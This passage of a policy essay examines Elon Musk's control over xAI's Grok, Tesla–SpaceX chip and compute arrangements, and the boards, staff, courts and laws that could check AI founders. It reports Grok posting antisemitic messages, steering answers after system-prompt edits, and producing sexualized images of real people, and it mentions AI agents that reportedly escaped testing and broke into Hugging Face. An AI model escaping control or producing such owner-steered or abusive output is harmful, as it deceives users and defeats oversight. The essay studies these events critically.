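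The first phase involves a $16.8 billion investment, and construction began in October 2026, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*. Planning documents allow for up to four phases and a total cost of $55 billion to $119 billion. Musk expects full production to start around the third quarter of 2028, according to the Russian-language article *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026). The companies eventually hope to make enough chips each year to use one terawatt of power, about 200 times the capacity of all Meta's data centers in October, but neither has run a plant like this before.

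Even with Terafab, Musk would still rely partly on outside companies. Intel joined the project in April to help with manufacturing, and he confirmed in October that he was also talking to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips (Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*).

It is also unclear how SpaceX and Tesla will divide the costs and the chips. SpaceX said in its May prospectus that the project was in "very early stages", with no agreed financial terms or binding commitments, as Electrek noted. Both companies have since started spending. SpaceX applied to Grimes County for the main plant, and Tesla reported progress on construction and equipment purchases at a related site in Austin, according to S&P Global.

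If chips were short in 2028 and the companies had not already agreed on firm shares of the output, Musk would decide whether the chips went to Tesla's robots or to Grok, because he would be giving the orders at both companies. The decision would resemble the H100 swap, but with far more at stake.

The companies also share Macrohard, Musk's project to build AI agents that can do the work of a software company. He announced in March 2026 that xAI and Tesla were developing it jointly as part of Tesla's investment agreement, with Grok directing Tesla software that operates a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse. As of May, the companies had not agreed who would own the resulting intellectual property, so Tesla's engineers could spend months on the software without knowing which company's shareholders will profit from it.

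### The lawsuit over xAI

Some Tesla shareholders think xAI should have belonged to Tesla from the start. In May and June 2024, shortly before Tesla moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas, several of them sued Musk and the other directors in Delaware. The lead plaintiffs were Rhode Island's public pension fund and a fund for bakers and truck drivers in Cleveland. They sued on Tesla's behalf, so any damages would normally go to the company.

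The plaintiffs in the Tesla lawsuits accused Musk of taking a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla when he founded xAI, after he had failed to combine Tesla with OpenAI. They also accused him of redirecting Tesla's money and staff to xAI and X while the board did nothing, and of selling billions of dollars of Tesla stock on inside information, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026).

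Musk's lawyers replied that the investors had failed to show that Tesla "had any legitimate interest" in the opportunity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors*. The argument has some merit, because Tesla makes AI that drives cars and controls robots, and a general chatbot is a different product.

But a post Musk wrote in January 2024 complicates that defense. He said he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of its votes, and would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. This suggests that he thought Tesla could do the work, and that his own voting power would help decide which of his companies got it.

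No court has ruled on who is right. On 13 April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David dismissed the case because of a bylaw Tesla adopted after moving to Texas. The bylaw requires lawsuits brought on Tesla's behalf to go to a Texas court. *Tesla Wins Chancery Suit Dismissal After Move To Texas* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that she held the bylaw also covered events before the move. The investors had criticized the move but had not argued that Tesla misled shareholders about what the bylaw would do.

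The Tesla investors appealed to Delaware's Supreme Court on 13 May (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026). The law professor Ann Lipton thought the dismissal looked like an attempt to "take the political heat off" Delaware, whose courts Musk had attacked for years. Another professor, Jessica Erickson, suggested that a company could receive a damaging request for documents and quickly move to another state before anyone sued (Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*).

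If the appeal fails, the investors can try again in Texas, but a rule Tesla adopted there in 2025 allows only holders of at least 3% of its shares to bring this kind of suit. At Tesla's value this autumn, that is about $48 billion of stock, several times Rhode Island's whole pension fund. In the almost two years between the first complaints and the dismissal, xAI merged with X and then became part of SpaceX, so a court would now find it much harder to give Tesla any part of the business.

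### Renting computers to Anthropic

Musk has also provided computing power to a rival outside his group, Anthropic. On 12 February 2026 he called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" in a post on X. Less than three months later, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's original data center in Memphis, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia processors.

The contract soon grew. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compare the terms that each company filed:

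| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date to give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The June contract covered about 325,000 processors at Colossus and the newer Colossus II. The totals are not guaranteed because either company can leave early. Anthropic expected to have the full October capacity by December.

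Renting out Colossus 1 made sense partly because SpaceX could not use it well itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking it to its other data centers because the connections were delayed and the chips didn't match. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Musk had spent three years getting processors for xAI, in one case at Tesla's expense, but they had not been enough to produce the leading model, and hundreds of thousands of them were worth more to a competitor.

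In the third quarter of 2026, one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million that quarter, after losing $2.5 billion in the first, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. The division also invested $16.4 billion in the third quarter, so Anthropic's payments equaled nearly a third of what Musk spent on expanding his own AI business.

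Anthropic is the biggest customer, but the startup Reflection AI also agreed in June to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had asked for a short lease so that it could reclaim the computing capacity if it needed more for itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or its own models. By October, Musk had agreed that neither side could leave before April 2027, giving up some of this freedom for more than twice the rent.

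How much power the SpaceX contracts give Musk over Anthropic depends on what other computing capacity Anthropic can rent. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and it also uses chips from Google and has agreements with Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD (Tesla Mag's *120,5 milliards de dollars*). The SpaceX contracts are at most about 13% of the $901 billion in commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November. Losing them suddenly would hurt Anthropic, particularly if every other data center was full, but probably would not stop its research. SpaceX would also lose its largest customer.

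In a fast takeoff, 90 days' notice to leave would protect Anthropic quite well. If AI systems had made its research ten times as fast, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 90 days as it used to make in about two and a half years. Musk could try to cut off the machines sooner and argue about the contract in court afterward. He would then have the processors, but under the contract Anthropic would still own its models and data, including Claude. SpaceX's technicians might be able to copy the model weights from machines in their own building, depending on security that outsiders cannot check.

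## How Musk manages xAI and its Grok models

In August 2026 Musk renamed a group chat with hundreds of SpaceX's AI engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". He warned them that anyone who wasted processors could lose their job, asked them to justify their use of computing power, and shared data showing that SpaceX was behind its rivals. The New York Times reported this in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

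Of the four founders, Musk has left by far the most public evidence of directing AI staff himself. As chief executive, he sent his message straight to engineers he could dismiss. Zuckerberg leaves building models mostly to Wang, and Brin writes memos but holds no executive post.

### The people under Musk

Senior researchers at xAI reported directly to Musk. They included Tony Wu, who was responsible for the company's basic models and their reasoning abilities (The Decoder, *Half of xAI’s co-founders have now left Elon Musk’s AI startup*, 2026), and Manuel Kroiss (TelecomLive, *xAI final co-founder Ross Nordeen departs*, 2026). Kroiss led pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

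Wu and another co-founder, Jimmy Ba, left about a week after SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. On 11 February Musk told the remaining staff that he was dividing xAI into four parts: the Grok chatbot, coding, the Imagine video product and Macrohard, the project to automate software companies. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

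A month later, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026)). By 28 March, all eleven of his xAI co-founders had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Eight of them had left since January.

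Musk filled the gaps partly by buying Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software with AI. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase in August. Cursor (2026) described Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early look at what the two companies could build together. On the day the deal closed, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*.

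Musk also replaced several data-center leaders with executives from SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. Michael Nicolls is president of the AI division, though Mediasat's *SpaceX exec who ran Starlink’s global sales and support is leaving* (2026) still described him in late November as the head of Starlink. Nicolls's background is in satellites, so Musk probably has to rely on lower-ranking researchers or his own judgment for hard questions about training.

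The priorities have kept changing. In September SpaceX ended its work on AI companions, and Tesla engineers on the Digital Optimus project reportedly moved to improving Grok. In November Nicolls told staff they were falling behind Anthropic, and he broke up the 60-person Imagine team, according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* (2026). Musk had made Imagine one of xAI's four parts nine months earlier.

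Staff departures did not stop Musk, who had SpaceX's money and could buy a whole company to replace them. The departures may have delayed him considerably, but it is hard to say how much of Grok's lag they caused, because Musk also blamed the way xAI was originally built.

### Why a system prompt is the quickest way to change a model

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation and that users don't normally see. *Don't Change My View*, a 2025 paper on detecting bias in models, reproduces the one that xAI used for Grok 4. Under this prompt, if a user demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the demand and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

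A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, so instructions placed at the start affect everything that follows. An engineer can edit those instructions to change the model's behavior from the next conversation on, without changing the weights, and can undo the edit just as quickly.

Retraining changes the model's weights. Staff have to collect or write examples of the behavior they want, run the training, and check that the model hasn't become worse at something else. A small adjustment might take days or weeks, and a new model takes months.

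Editing a system prompt is quick but crude. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025) that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word. Adding one sentence about politics to the prompt can change answers that its author did not consider.

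Users can often get a chatbot to repeat its instructions, but those instructions won't show a preference that comes from training. Edits to prompts are therefore easier to detect than changes in training, which may be partly why they make up most of the known cases at xAI.

### Orders, initiative and accidents

When Grok's answers shift in a direction Musk would like, he may have ordered the change, or an employee may have made it without asking him. The change may also be a side effect of training or of an instruction written for another purpose.

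| When | What Grok did | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Ignored sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee's initiative, on xAI's account |
| May 2025 | Raised "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | A deliberate edit by someone xAI did not name |
| July 2025 | Posted antisemitic messages | A side effect of instructions that suited Musk |
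| July 2025 | Changed its view of the greatest threat to the West | Musk's order |
| July 2025 | Looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own | A side effect of training |
| From late 2025 | Undressed real people in photos | Unclear who set the rules, but Musk joined in |

In February 2025, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most disinformation on X. Using a setting that displayed the model's reasoning, they found an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and its head of engineering at the time, said that an employee who used to work at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that he called the change "obviously not in line with our values" and that xAI reversed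 it after users reported it.

No independent evidence confirms or contradicts Babuschkin's account. If he was right, one person could change the instructions behind a chatbot used by millions without a colleague's approval. The edit did not fully work, because Grok still called Musk a "notable contender".

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X. Grok then began telling people who had asked about other things about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk grew up. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that one of them had asked about a baseball player's salary. Grok stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of the replies.

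xAI said late the next day that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and it began publishing Grok's prompts (TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*).

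But xAI did not say who had made the edit, as Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* pointed out. Many people suspected Musk because he had often raised the subject. An employee might equally have made the edit to please or embarrass him. The word "unauthorized" is some evidence that Musk did not order the edit, since he could have authorized it, but only xAI knows whether the word was accurate.

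Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". In early July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved it and that users would notice the difference, according to nextpit. In the new prompt, xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media was biased, according to Fortune (2025), and another line encouraged politically incorrect answers. On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness that day.

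In an apology on X a few days later, xAI blamed outdated code that was active for 16 hours and made Grok echo users' extremist posts. This explanation does not rule out the prompt as another cause. Musk probably did not want this result, which embarrassed him just before the launch of Grok 4. He did want Grok to be less deferential to the press, and the people who tried to make that change lost control of what Grok wrote.

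In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's long-standing worries, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

This is the best evidence of Musk's personal command over a model. He announced the change in public, and the answer moved toward his opinion, though he may not have made the change himself. No other founder in this comparison has such a direct public record leading from a complaint to a change in what a model tells people.

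In July 2025, days after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. He found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, and suspected that Grok searched for Musk's views because it associated itself with xAI and xAI with Musk.

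xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when someone asked Grok for an opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to discourage this. If that account is right, nobody had to order Grok to consult Musk. The habit arose from what the model had learned about who made it.

In late 2025, users discovered they could tag Grok on X and have it sexualize photographs of real women and children. In January, The New York Times (2026) reported estimates that Grok had produced millions of such images within days.

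It isn't publicly known who decided that Grok should accept these requests. Musk clearly knew about the trend, because he took part in it. Masnick and Bode, who write for the technology blog Techdirt, describe how he had Grok put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect". After the press reported that people were making such images of children, he said that anyone who misused Grok in this way would "suffer consequences".

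X later limited image editing to paying subscribers. *Grok Is a Straight Shooter* (Anirban, 2026) reports that X says it blocks edits that put real people in swimwear or underwear where local law forbids it. Regulators opened investigations, and in March three teenagers sued xAI. Musk's influence here lay mainly in what he allowed. He could have had the feature turned off on the day he joined in, but he treated it as a joke.

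### Measuring the changes

A single answer is weak evidence because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days. In September 2025, Stuart Thompson and colleagues at The New York Times published a more systematic test, *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*. They asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, through its programming interface. Each time, they gave it one of xAI's past system prompts, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. This separates the prompts' effects from those of any retraining.

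FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025 xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Later edits brought Grok back closer to neutral (Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*). Musk was complaining that summer that Grok was too "woke", so he presumably did not want any answers to move left.

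A newer test measured Grok at one point in time, not how it changed. For the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models, again through their programming interfaces, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. The consumer apps had refused to choose. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* gives the main results, and UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports a smaller test without web search.

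| Test | xAI's Grok 4.7 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Web search on, nearly 500 races | Republicans in 92% of answers | Democrats in 97% of answers |
| Web search off, 30 races | No choice in 27, Democrats in 3 | Democrats in 24, a Republican in 1, no choice in 5 |

Without web access, Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared, while GPT's preference for Democrats remained. Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, concluded that Grok's choices depended largely on what it searched for and which sites it used. Grok cited posts on X in 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%.

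Someone at xAI may have steered those searches. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers couldn't read or remove. These tokens may just be routine instructions for using tools. xAI promised in 2025 to publish its prompts, but outsiders who use the programming interface still can't check all the text Grok receives.

### An encyclopedia written by Grok

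Musk considers Wikipedia left-wing propaganda, and since October 2025 xAI has also used its model to write an online rival, Grokipedia. Through Grokipedia, an owner's preferences could reach people who don't talk to Grok. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) notes that other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

Koch and Posztos compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a separate language model estimated the probability that the author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between the two probabilities. In February 2026, Grokipedia's lean was to the right of Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, by 0.126 on average. For 590 Democrats, the average difference between the two encyclopedias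 was almost zero.

Koch and Posztos found that the politicians' own views explain this pattern better than favoritism toward Republicans does. They used a standard score that places members of Congress from left to right by their votes. For each step to the right on that score, Grokipedia's lean rose about twice as much as Wikipedia's (0.437 against 0.210). Grokipedia exaggerates how conservative the conservatives are and how liberal the most liberal members are, perhaps because the model describes each politician as their supporters would.

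They also tested directly for Musk's influence. His political committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000 on each of 27 Republicans' races. Those candidates' biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The gap of 0.016 is well within the range of chance (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072). This result rules out a large favor to the 27 candidates but not a small one.

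### How far the reach goes

Musk can change what Grok tells the public overnight, as he did with its answer about fertility. He needed no shareholder or board vote, only engineers willing to make the edit. His control over Grok's public answers is about as direct as a founder's could be.

It is much less certain that Musk can control Grok's deeper tendencies. Grok has kept contradicting him on politics, as Platformer noted in 2025, although he owns it and has complained about it for years. If he could easily have removed those tendencies through training, he would probably have done so before publicly promising a fix. Changing Grok's prompts gave him faster results, but it also led to answers he did not want and, in July 2025, a scandal.

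Musk was not the only person who could control Grok, either. If xAI's accounts are true, employees changed Grok's instructions twice in 2025 without permission, and one change protected Musk while the other embarrassed him. When a founder can control a model by editing a short text file, there is a risk that others with access to the file will change it without permission.

Users caught the prompt edits quickly because Grok answers the public, often in posts that anyone can read. They could not have caught similar edits to a model that xAI used only for its own research. These cases do not show that Musk has trained Grok to be secretly loyal to him, but its public answers would probably not reveal such loyalty.

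## What could stop a controlling founder

One of Grok's answers changed overnight after Musk complained about it. Most people who might want to block an order from Musk, Zuckerberg, Page or Brin would need months or years. Only three groups could plausibly block one within days: directors, if they met immediately; engineers with scarce skills; and the American government.

| Check | Who can use it | Likely speed | Can it halt an act? |
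|---|---|---|---|
| Board vote | Directors | Hours to days | Yes, until the founder replaces them |
| Safety framework | Managers | Days | Only if the chief executive accepts it |
| Refusal to work | Staff | Hours to weeks | Yes, if enough of them refuse |
| Lawsuit | Shareholders | Usually years | Rarely; it mostly leads to payments |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Months so far | Yes, within the EU market |
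| State AI laws | State officials | Months or more | Mostly no; they lead to reports and fines |
| White House accord | The companies themselves | First deadlines from December 2026 | No |
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Hours | Yes, for foreign nationals' access |

### Directors and their committees

A board can act quickly against a founder who lacks voting control. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jensen Huang, founder and chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, became caught up in a scandal about his private life and national security. He addressed it in a message to employees on 8 November 2026 and resigned four days later, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Nvidia has one vote per share and Huang owns only a few percent of the company, so he could not threaten to replace the directors.

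But Huang got his job back eleven days after he resigned. The board had said on 17 November that it did not intend to reinstate him, then changed its mind after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Even when no shareholder controls a board, it may give way to pressure from a president.

Directors at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have less freedom than Nvidia's, because the founders can, within days or weeks, replace a board that refuses them. A board committee is no safer, because the directors choose its members and the founder elects the directors. Stock-exchange rules define an independent director mainly as someone who has no job at the company or significant business with it, so a person who owes a board seat entirely to Zuckerberg can qualify.

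A committee has bargaining power when the founder needs its approval. Zuckerberg bargained with Meta's special committee over non-voting shares because he wanted a deal that would survive a lawsuit. He doesn't need a committee's approval to release an AI model, so committee members could ask him to wait but would have to persuade the full board to forbid the release.

### The companies' own safety frameworks

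Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI have each published a safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and respond if it finds them. Under the 2025 versions, each company decides for itself whether to release a model.

| Developer | Who decides, under the 2025 framework | Can the founder overrule them? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Senior managers | Yes, as chief executive |
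| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils review models that near a dangerous ability | Pichai can; Page and Brin would have to go through the board |
| xAI | Management, with staff assigned to particular risks | Yes, as chief executive |

Meta's framework committed it to stop developing a model that could enable a catastrophe if Meta could not reduce the risk enough. That is a strong promise, but Zuckerberg's subordinates judge whether a model has reached that point. xAI set numerical limits. Grok was supposed to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted help, such as with biological weapons, and to lie in fewer than half of its answers on a test of honesty under pressure. Numerical limits leave less room for argument, but a model could lie in nearly half of its answers and still pass the honesty test.

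A founder who dislikes a limit can also have the framework rewritten. California law makes this a little harder. Since January 2026, big AI developers have had to publish their frameworks, follow them, and explain any important change within 30 days. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. At its 2026 rate, Meta spends that much on data centers and other equipment roughly every four minutes. Neither the fine nor the embarrassment would stop a release, though the embarrassment would probably bother Zuckerberg more.

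### Staff who refuse or leave

In 2018 Google's staff discovered that the company was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage with AI, under a contract called Project Maven. Thousands signed a letter of protest that spring, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran until the following March.

The staff clearly won, but the victory was slow and limited. Google finished the work it had promised, and neither Page nor Brin appeared determined to keep the contract. Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in 2025. Employees changed the company's policy for several years but gained no lasting right to decide it.

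Staff at OpenAI acted much faster in November 2023. The board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the following week, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

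OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no shareholder could replace them. They lost because OpenAI would have been worth very little without its engineers. Many of those engineers also had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The engineers in this case had the power to reverse a decision in days, which gives some hope that engineers could restrain a founder. But they used that power to bring back a chief executive whom the board was trying to control. If Meta's directors dismissed Zuckerberg to stop a dangerous training run, his staff might side with him too, especially if their shares were about to become more valuable.

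The timing of resignations also matters. Musk's xAI co-founders left over about three years, which gave him time to replace them. Two dozen engineers who ran one essential system could do more to halt an order if they all walked out on the same morning, but they would have to know what the founder was planning, which is less likely if he tells only a few people.

Employees who are unable to stop a plan can still report it, and California protects those at these companies who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger. The authorities would then need some power to act on the report.

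### What a court can undo

A controlling founder who harms the company may have broken a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its owners. How strictly a judge reviews his conduct depends on whether he had a personal stake in the decision.

Judges normally accept a business decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care, even if it turned out badly. They are much stricter when a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal. Stites & Harbison's *Second Time's No Charm* lists the reasons: he may retaliate against the company, go around its board, or use deals with his other businesses to extract value from it. In such cases, Delaware's courts have traditionally applied the entire fairness test, which generally requires the defendants to prove that both the price and the negotiations were fair.

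An order to train or release a model usually isn't a deal between the founder and his company, so a court would apply the lenient standard if shareholders sued over the order, however dangerous the model was. Shareholders would have a better chance if they challenged a transaction that funded the model, such as a merger or a new class of shares.

Even then, shareholders might lose. Tesla bought the solar-panel company SolarCity for $2.6 billion in 2016, when Musk owned about 22% of each company, according to McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Tesla’s 2016 Acquisition of SolarCity* (2023). Shareholders sought over $13 billion from Musk, arguing that he had dominated Tesla's board and made it overpay for SolarCity, which they said was insolvent. According to Justia's *In Re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, the trial judge assumed that Musk was a controlling shareholder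 and applied the entire fairness standard, but found the deal fair.

Musk won even though Tesla had not appointed a special committee to negotiate for it (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2023, *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee*). Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in June 2023, seven years after the purchase. If the shareholders had won, Musk would have owed Tesla money, but Tesla would almost certainly have kept SolarCity.

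Musk's 2018 pay plan at Tesla gave him options to buy 1% of the company's shares each time it passed one of twelve sets of targets, and by early 2023 it had passed them all. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine shares, sued in 2018 on Tesla's behalf. In January 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that Musk had controlled the negotiations and annulled the whole plan, then worth about $56 billion. Tesla's shareholders approved it again that June, but the judge held that a second vote could not fix the flaws in the original process.

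On 19 December 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court restored Musk's options. Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk’s 2018 Pay Package*, explain that annulment requires a court to return everyone to where they started. But Musk could not take back six years of work, and Tesla's shareholders could not return what they had gained from it. Tornetta had asked only for annulment, so the court awarded $1 in damages. The justices did not decide whether the plan had been fair (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award*, 2025).

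The same reasoning would make it hard for a court to undo most of what a founder might do with AI. Although a judge can cancel unissued shares, nobody can withdraw model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or erase what a laboratory's researchers learned from a training run.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users, investors accused Zuckerberg and the board of letting Facebook break a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019, and the investors sought about $8 billion from the defendants. The trial began in July 2025, seven years into the case. The defendants settled on its second day for what turned out to be $190 million, and Zuckerberg kept all of his votes.

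A court can act much faster before a deal closes. A Delaware judge can freeze a transaction within days or weeks if shareholders show that they will probably win and that money could not repair the harm later. Investors were able to sue in time to stop Facebook's first plan for non-voting shares because the company had to announce the plan, but no company has to tell its shareholders before it starts a training run.

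### Delaware and Texas make suits harder

In March 2025 Delaware changed its corporation law to make it easier for controlling shareholders to defend their deals. Most conflicted deals now avoid the entire-fairness test if either a committee of directors without a stake in the deal or a majority of the other shareholders' votes approves them. A controller usually needed both approvals to avoid the test before the change, and still needs both when buying out all the other shareholders.

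Under the 2025 law, a judge will also generally presume that a director has no stake in a deal if the board finds that the director is independent under stock-exchange rules. Critics said the law protected the most powerful shareholders at everyone else's expense. Supporters wanted to keep companies from following Tesla out of Delaware. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in early 2026, in a case about the energy company Clearway.

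This should help Zuckerberg against the investors who are suing over Meta's Class C shares. The investors may have to show that something was wrong with the special committee before a judge will consider whether the terms were fair.

Texas went further in 2025, when it allowed companies to require that shareholders own 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. Tesla and SpaceX now set that minimum, and Tornetta's nine shares would have fallen far short of it. Texas law also protects directors unless the plaintiff proves something as serious as fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. A SpaceX investor would also have to overcome the company's arbitration clause.

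### European and state law

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion, which is about what it now spends on new equipment in two weeks.

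Restricting access could hurt Meta more, but the Commission has been slow to use its powers. Its AI Office first sent formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about such incidents on 6 November, almost four months after that attack.

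ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters the Commission always begins by requesting information. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

The AI Act may not cover the models that would matter most in a takeoff. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules while a developer was testing a model, unless the model got out and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act would not apply even then, because they read it as covering only models already on the market. On either reading, a founder could probably use a powerful model for AI research inside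 his company for months before the Commission could object.

The Commission's treatment of Grok is also discouraging. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after users had Grok undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, and that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. The investigation was still open on 3 December, although few kinds of content are so plainly illegal. The American government has also been pressing the EU to enforce the Act less strictly.

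American states mostly require AI developers to disclose information. California's law is unusual and valuable in covering models that a company uses only internally. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. They must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October to create a way to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of these laws gives an official the job of routinely approving training runs.

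A founder can also fight a state law. xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department filed its own suit. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. The state had other reasons to revise the Act, so xAI's suit may have contributed little to the change.

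### The White House accord

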